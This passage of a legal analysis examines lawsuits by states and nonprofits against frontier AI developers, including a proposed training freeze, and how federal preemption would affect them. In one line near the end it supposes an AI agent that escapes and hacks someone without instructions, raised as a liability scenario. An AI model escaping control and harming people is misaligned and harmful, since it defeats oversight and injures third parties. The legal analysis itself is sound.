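Private plaintiffs who win can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages. A judge would have to define "more capable" precisely enough for engineers to obey, then supervise five companies' research, perhaps for years. California judges can decline to apply this law when a case would make them decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, and that may be the companies' best defense. Before the nonprofits sued, lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution about using the courts to prevent an AI disaster.

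A freeze would also apply nationwide in practice. A California court can order a company under its jurisdiction to stop doing something outside the state, and four of the five companies have their headquarters in California. But the presumption against applying California's laws outside the state covers the Unfair Competition Law too, and SpaceX could invoke that presumption for the models it trains in Tennessee. The federal Constitution also sets limits. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change its lawful conduct in other states.

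An order covering only decisions made in California would be easier to defend, but a company could more easily avoid it by moving its researchers. A freeze limited to these five defendants would also let their competitors continue. No defendant had responded to the complaint by November 13, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### Which claims would survive a savings clause?

The table assumes that Congress bars states from regulating frontier development but saves generally applicable law.

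| Claim or order | Would it survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false safety claims | Very likely | The same rule applies to every product |
| Arkansas's claims of negligence and defective design | Probably, for penalties or damages | Traditional tort law, though a conflict with a federal rule could still defeat them |
| Arkansas's children's privacy claim | Probably | The law covers online services generally |
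| Halt to OpenAI's testing until it adds safeguards | Doubtful | The order would regulate development |
| Freeze on training more capable models | Probably not | The order would control development directly |
| Ban on offering such models to Californians | Uncertain | The order concerns deployment, but only because of the model's abilities |

Most of the eight states' claims would therefore survive, while the nonprofits would lose most of what they want. The White House's proposal to stop states from penalizing developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct" would protect developers less than it seems to. It could block a suit over a terrorist's use of a model, but it might not block one over an agent that escaped and hacked someone without instructions, because no third party was involved.

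The July version of the FRONTIER Act could produce nearly the opposite result. A training freeze is not on its list of subjects where federal law would displace state law, so the nonprofits' suit might survive unless a court found a conflict with the federal rules. Arizona's claim that OpenAI hid hacking incidents is much closer to the listed subjects, which include incident reports, and would depend on the bill's exception for general laws.

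A new federal law could also affect pending suits. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that courts generally apply a new statute when deciding whether to grant an injunction, because an injunction governs future conduct. They are more reluctant to apply it to liability for past conduct. If Congress acted in 2027, the states might therefore still collect penalties for what OpenAI told consumers in 2026 but lose any injunction controlling its later research.
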